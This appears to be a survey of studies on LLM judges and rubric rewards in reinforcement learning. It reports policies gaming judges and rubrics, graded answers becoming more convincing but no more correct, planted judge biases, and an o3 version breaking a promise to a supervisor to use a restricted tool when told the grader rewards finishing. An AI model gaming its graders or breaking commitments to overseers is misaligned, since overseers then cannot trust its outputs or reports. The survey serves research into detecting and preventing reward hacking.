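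For tasks with checkable answers, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures accuracy instead of quality and replaces the judge with a majority vote. If a model answers 17 in 40% of its samples and the rest are spread over many wrong numbers, the vote will almost always pick 17. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward computed from a language model's own probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the model would almost never write a right one.

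In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational gaps, as in the route problem, from aesthetic and factual ones. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap tended to close with more training. After further training on a changed answer, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both it and the old one. A judge like this would pass both a response with current medical guidance and one with the guidance it replaced.

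A gap measured before training is also a poor guide to the gap on later responses, because it is an average over what the model writes before training, and training changes what the model writes.

### Rubric Curriculum RL

*Rubric Curriculum RL*, from researchers at Oxford and Microsoft, describes a method meant to exploit the gap while limiting reward hacking. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. It compares every pair among eight rollouts on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's reward for that criterion is its win rate against the other seven.

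Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Suppose the third criterion has just arrived, and a story wins six of its seven comparisons on it, but only three and four on the older two. Its reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68.$$

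The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps based on a test in which they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. The researchers change the target at that point to keep the early benefit and avoid the decline.

After about 1,300 steps, Qwen3-4B's stories beat those of the untrained model 73.9% of the time, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred them 70.5% of the time. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the win rate was 57.5%. The win rate grew with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

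For fiction, the pairwise comparisons seem to matter more than the changing criteria, because comparing pairs on a fixed rubric already gave 69.6%. On HealthBench, the changing criteria seem to matter more. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, the same curriculum with absolute scores by 13.4%, and a fixed rubric with absolute scores by 8.3%. The researchers suggest that medical criteria are easier to score one response at a time.

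They describe the method as needing no new data, annotations or stronger models. That is true of the judge, but people had to write the criteria for fiction, and the 13 medical criteria came from HealthBench's own evaluation rubrics. The judge's weights are also fixed, so the policy can still exploit any mistake the judge makes under every criterion, however often the criteria change.

### What a pass is worth

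Some arithmetic shows how a useful judge can become a poor one without changing. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The pass rate $p$, and the probability that a passed answer is right, are

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a\,t}{p}.$$

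Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the judge passes 95% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. It then passes 78.6% of all answers, and 73% of those are right. This is higher than the original 60%, so training on the passed answers can help.

Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more plausible, so that the judge passes 80% of them. The pass rate rises to 89%, but only 64% of passed answers are right. The average reward has risen ten points although the policy is no more accurate, and the reward has lost most of its usefulness as a signal for the next round of training.

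### Self-play on school math

Zhou (2026) observed a more extreme version of this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate checker compared the final answers with the known solutions, but its results were never used in prompts or rewards.

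To see what happens when a policy gives many wrong answers, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a short format with its reasoning switched off. Across three random seeds and all 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the seed with complete figures for the judge, about 28% of passed answers were correct before training and about 21% afterwards, barely higher than the rate for unjudged answers.

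The model being trained was also the judge, so it might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou froze the starting model and had it judge wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions, from before and after training. It passed 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers it passed were shorter on average than the earlier ones, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

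Judges not used in training also accepted them. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, for the seed with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all agree | 43.8% | 55.2% |

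Llama also began to reject more right answers, so the difference between its pass rates for right and wrong answers fell from 27 points to 8, even though the increase for Llama looks modest. Rewarding the policy only when all three judges agreed made the results worse, and the three then agreed on 73% of the policy's wrong answers.

When Zhou used the hidden checker instead of the judge to assign rewards and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's pass rate stayed in line with it. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's reward, not by DPO itself.

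The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. From the formula for $p$, the pass rate exceeds accuracy by

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1 - a.$$

With reasoning on, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the excess after self-play was only 9 to 13 points. A model has little room to overrate its own answers on problems it can usually solve, and much more on tasks at the edge of its ability.

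The result is also less consistent with another model. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose sharply in three of five seeds while accuracy stayed flat, but the pass rate didn't rise in the other two.

### An independent answer before the verdict

Zhou attributes this to anchoring. A judge that sees a worked answer tends to follow it, even when it is told to solve the problem independently. After self-play, the judge given this instruction still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers.

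A "de-anchored" judge must give its own final answer before it may use the policy's answer, and it passes the policy's answer only if the two match. In one version, the policy's answer stays in the prompt, but the judge must first write "My answer:" and a number. In the other, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the system then compares the two. Both versions passed only about 1% of the wrong answers, and the second passed 97% of the right ones.

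A wrong answer can now pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. Unlike with an ordinary judge, the share of wrong answers that pass therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was 7%.

The blind version also prevented inflation when used as a training reward. Over three seeds, it passed none of the policy's roughly 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

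These conditions suit the method well. The model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy in the restricted format, a much wider gap than one could expect in most self-judging systems. In the Gemma replication, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens and the blind solver had 2,048, so the extra room to reason may explain part of the difference. The solver there was Qwen3-4B, so the policy no longer judged itself.

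Committing to its own solution before grading doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. In a programming test that involved no training, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. When Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, the rate at which it passed the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 points, and committing to its own solution first raised that gap to 64. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 38 points to 23.

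Essays and research plans have no final answer to match, so the method doesn't apply to them as it stands. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric first, but hasn't tested this.

### Judge ability and the policy–judge gap

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares two accounts of judge hacking. In the first, hacking becomes serious only when the policy becomes more capable than its judge. That would be reassuring for self-judging, because a policy can't surpass itself, at least if the judge is kept up to date with the policy during training. In the second, the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy.

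Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, pairing them with frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in 12 combinations. Each judge received the problem and the solution, and the reward came from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang measured hacking with the "fooled fraction".

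$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0},$$

where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that passed at the start and $f$ the share that pass now. If the share rises from 27% to 86%, the policy has found about 81% of the room there was.

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.98 against the 1.5B judge, 0.82 against the 3B judge and 0.37 against the 7B judge.

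Judge size wasn't a reliable guide across model families. Against the same policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

The speed of hacking also went against the gap account in two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance. One compared the 0.5B policy graded by the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy graded by the 7B judge. The first pair had the larger gap, which should have protected the judge, but its policy reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 in the second pair. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, but Wang cites other work that found hacking gets worse with such judges.

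The combination closest to self-judging paired the 1.5B policy with a 1.5B judge from the same family. On held-out problems, the share of the policy's answers that the judge passed rose from 78% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Matching the judge to the policy evidently doesn't prevent this if both are weak.

Even the 7B judge passed some obvious mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge gave this answer a score of 0.82.

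No combination raised greedy accuracy (accuracy when the model always writes its most probable token) by more than four points. When the reward was for correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller policy still showed no clear gain. The judge therefore can't be the only reason the smaller policy failed to improve.

### Doubts inherited from a judge

A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance was above one half.

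Training with lenient judges led the policies to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a frozen Qwen judge accepted only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be correct. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which it rated 96% likely to be correct, because the threshold was above 98%.

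Before training, Llama could name 187 other capitals of former states. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of them, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia, though it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had learned to withhold answers it could still give.

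Strictness explains part of this. When the researchers added random rejections to an answer key until policies trained on it abstained as often, Llama still refused 50% of these capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, they set the verdicts on those answers by hand and used a threshold as lenient as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all twelve were "reject".

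Errors about single answers spread to new questions much less. When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that question. Judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers to training questions 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but only 3 points more often on new questions. An isolated error gives the policy no pattern, such as "questions about former states", to apply to a new question.

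A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges shared the same doubt. Their vote still led the two policies to refuse to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew.

One form of self-generated reward did much better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 matched, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way refused to answer 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals, and on average they did about as well as policies trained with the real answer key. In one of six settings, where Qwen was often confidently wrong, they scored 3.4 points lower.

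This is encouraging for self-training, but it isn't self-judging in the usual sense, because the model never evaluates a response. Voting also needs short answers that a program can match. The researchers did not test whether a policy judging its own answers would have the same doubts about former states as the separate judges did.

### Self-preference and shared errors

Many studies report that language models prefer their own responses to those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this with criteria that a program can check. It takes only the criteria a response failed and counts how often a judge passed them anyway. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own responses and 20% in unrelated models' responses, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

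On programming problems, the ratio was significantly above 1 for most of the 12 judges. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20, but it was the most accurate judge there (97%), so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. On HealthBench, where a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while both Llama judges graded their own outputs more harshly than those of others. The bias changed some models' HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe an error were more vulnerable to it than positive ones, as were criteria about communication compared with those about accuracy. The bias was stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading.

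A judge that passes its own wrong answer may favor its own style, or it may be unable to see the mistake it made when writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) separates these explanations using questions on which the judge's own response was worse than a competitor's. As a control, it replaces the judge's response with one from another model that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge prefers the replacement as often as it preferred its own response, authorship can't be the reason.

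On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On difficult math problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 33% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose others'. Some models therefore still show a real self-preference, which tends to be stronger in larger models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies text style and the judge's training data as two influences on this preference.

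The distinction matters for training because a self-judging policy scores only its own responses. If the judge favors all of them equally, the bonus cancels under GRPO, like any uniform drift in scores. The preference does harm only when some rollouts look more like the model's usual writing than others. Training would then reward those rollouts and make the policy's writing more uniform.

Averaging more verdicts doesn't remove errors that the policy and the judge share. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the full bicarbonate dose is safe to give at once. Some of its rollouts recommend the full dose and others, by chance, a cautious one. The judge is the same model, so it makes the same error and scores the dangerous rollouts higher. Sampling more verdicts only makes those scores more consistent. A rubric that states the right dose would correct the error, because the judge would no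 longer have to rely on its own knowledge.

Using a different model as judge removes self-preference but only some of the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

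### Frozen judges and judges that change

Little of this evidence comes from a judge whose weights change along with the policy's, as they would in joint training.

| Study | Judge | Judge's weights during training |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Copy of the starting policy | Frozen |
| Zhou, self-play | The model being trained | Not specified for the second round |
| Zhou, test of wrong answers | Copy of the starting policy | Frozen |
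| Wang | Separate models | Frozen |
| Yue and Vance | Separate models | Frozen |
| Pombal and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues | The model that wrote the response | No training |

In Zhou's self-play, one model wrote the answers, judged them and received the updates, but Zhou doesn't say whether the updated weights also judged the answers in the second round. This matters less for the main conclusion because the wrong answers also fooled the original judge in the frozen test.

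The failures with frozen judges are still relevant when the policy and judge share weights, because they show that a policy can exploit a judge that doesn't change. A changing judge could learn to catch the policy's new errors, particularly if outside labels keep correcting it, or it could drift towards accepting them. Ye and colleagues got better medical responses with a refreshed judge than with a frozen one, whereas Dash and colleagues saw training collapse when the policy and judge shared weights without safeguards. No experiment here tests the same self-judging policy with both a frozen and a changing judge and checks the answers from each run against the truth.

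### Does learning to judge teach a model to seek reward?

A model trained jointly as writer and judge also gets a lot of practice at predicting which responses score well. It might start using that knowledge when it writes, and aim for what the judge rewards instead of what the user or developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader (a judge, checker or monitor) rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, with no idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well while the grader rewards good behavior.

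The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents say that the grader prefers some feature $f$ and that the developer prefers its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f).$$

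A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads them in its prompt may infer that it is being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies its method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they said that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. The gap also tended to grow on coding tasks, where the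 grader's described preferences were about harmless matters such as the type of quotation marks.

As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not test joint training. Their design cannot separate the effect of practice at judging from the effects of the rest of reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that a policy can become more sensitive to its grader without sharing weights with a judge, so using separate networks may not prevent reward-seeking.

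Joint training might add to the problem by giving the policy more accurate beliefs about the judge. But knowing the judge better doesn't have to change what the model aims for, and learning from human labels what makes a response good might help it serve users better. To help settle this, a team could train one policy with a frozen judge and another jointly, using the same prompts and human labels, and compare their grader gaps at several points in training.

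## How policies exploit judges and incomplete rubrics

Using a separate judge removes the problems of shared weights, but the policy can still raise its reward without writing better responses. It can exploit judge errors, where the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or rubric gaps, where every verdict is right but the rubric omits something that matters.

Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question never explains why the first correction should be partial, but the judge credits the explanation anyway. This is a judge error, which a better judge would avoid. Now suppose another response meets all seven criteria but also recommends an unrelated drug that would harm the patient. Even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because no criterion mentions the drug.

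### Judge errors under a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, measures the two failures separately. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the larger open model GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades were never used as rewards.

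The table compares the two training judges with the majority of the reference judges, on responses from the untrained policy.

| Training judge | Field | Same verdict | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
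| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice because it is cheap, and Gunjal and colleagues used it as a judge too.

To see what training teaches a policy, the researchers looked only at criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. They tested each policy on 300 prompts every 25 steps. Let $N_{i,k} = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ on prompt $i$ now but did not at the previous test, and let $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three reference judges reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that are wrong:

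$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

Suppose a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges reject the one with weight 3. The rate is 3/10, or 0.3. If only two judges reject it, the rate is 0, so the measure is cautious.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Making the policy larger didn't help, since under the weak medical judge the rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

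The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so it should be checked against the rewards. Under the weak medical judge, the reward computed from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By these measures, training with even the weak judge improved the policy, but the improvement stopped about halfway through.

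*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce such a divergence, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by a constant. But a bias towards some kind of response could, because its effect grows if the policy writes more responses of that kind. It therefore matters whether the reference judges agree with people.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked this using about 6,400 verdicts by medical and scientific experts. On macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on passes and on failures, the reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. When it disagrees with the reference judges, it may sometimes be right, so some of the 15% to 28% of credits counted as wrong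 in its runs may be correct. The experts graded responses from older models under different rubrics, so this check measures the judges' general competence, not the accuracy of their verdicts in these runs.

### Three types of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types. The examples here use the bicarbonate question to illustrate the types.

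| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the period over which to give it. The response states only the dose. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about overcorrection. The response recommends a low dose, and the judge infers the warning. |
| Matching imprecisely | 29.4% | The criterion asks what the base deficit indicates. The response talks about acid–base balance in general. |

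The judge already had instructions to pass a compound criterion only if the response met every part. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that rubric judging has limits that are not specific to one model. But the mix may look stable partly because the same two models diagnosed and sorted every case.

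*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in judges and checkers, also describes wrong acceptance as the main failure of rubric judges. It cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every test response, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. Its target is the responses the policy can write when the rubric is in its prompt. On medical prompts, the reference judges gave the untrained policy's responses 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it.

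At each test, the current policy writes ten responses to every prompt with the rubric in view. The same policy then computes how probable those responses are with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}\right].$$

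If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy is learning to answer from the question alone as it would with the rubric. RGSD, the judge-free method of Rezaei and colleagues, trains a policy to close a similar gap directly.

Under both weak judges, $\Delta$ peaked in the middle of training and then flattened or reversed. Under both strong judges, it kept moving towards zero until the end. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judges' own scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they did not indicate the earlier peak.

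The researchers ruled out two other explanations for $\Delta$ approaching zero. Responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout the weak-judge runs, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain it. Response length doesn't explain it either, because $\Delta$ stalled in the run where medical responses grew most. They grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one.

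Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ had a small practical benefit in these runs. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

The measure also can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out, because its target is a response that satisfies the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, $\Delta$ was still improving at the end of training, even though by then judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

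### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

That preference comes from a second test, on 500 medical prompts, in which the three reference judges compared the untrained model's responses with those of the final policy trained under the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

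The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

According to all three judges, completeness improved and overall quality declined. Training with a strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science. Even in the best run, which used the strong judge in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

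The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the result. They listed conciseness among five qualities to score and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they work against the style that training had produced. No people compared the two models' responses, so the evidence that quality fell comes entirely from language models.

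To look for a cause in the rubrics, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require claims to be true or forbid certain content carried 8.6%. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but much harder to foresee how an answer could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked models to predict pitfalls.

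During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add with a stock sentence, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria a response satisfied. The extra errors therefore seem to come from saying more, although a correlation can't establish that the rubrics caused the change.

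HealthBench shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Accuracy and things to avoid account for 22.5% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the strong judge rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but its overall rating without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Higher HealthBench scores are a common argument for rubric training, and this drop is a reason to treat those scores with caution.

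Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not try rubrics that weight errors more heavily, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

Some rubrics are mistaken as well as incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less damage. A model that writes rubrics would not reverse every criterion by accident, but it can get an individual one badly wrong.

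*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose evidence supports no definite answer. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so an honest answer must explain that no figure follows from them. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", as if missing trials meant zero probability. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

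Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers classify answers as dishonest. Three configurations of the classifier model gave rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% on the same set of 45 rubrics and answers. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy normally can't do during training, so the benchmark measures what a rubric would reward, and a policy might never find the answer that exploits it.

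### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

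where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The main runs use $\alpha = 0.5$. A response with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature thus earns as much as one with a clean score of 0.9 and no feature.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. In each run, the researchers planted one of four biases: a preference for certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, or a fixed three-part format. They tested each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

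Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The researchers dated its onset to the step when the full reward had clearly diverged from the clean score and the feature was clearly common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
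|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | No hacking | – |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | – | No hacking | – |

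The last column gives HealthBench scores for the first dataset and scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the second. Policies trained without a planted bias scored 47.4 and 33.3. The self-praising policies scored lower than the untrained model, which scored 42.8 and 31.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, so a general test with a language model as judge might not reveal the damage.

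The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Within each dataset, the policy found biases with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that as the policy learns to write good answers, it produces more of the features that often accompany them, but not more of those that interfere with the task. There were only six runs, though, and the order is less consistent across the two datasets.

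Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. In every hacked run except the one with the format bias, the rewarded feature became at least 40 percentage points more common in the next 100 steps. The format was probably harder to produce, since Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but did not make the format spread faster.

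### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onset of exploitation is known in CHERRL, it can also be used to test detectors. The researchers built an agent that reads training logs containing the step, prompt, response, total score and rubric, but cannot see the clean score or the planted bias. The agent compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how often the suspected pattern occurs, and narrows the search to the steps where it began to spread.

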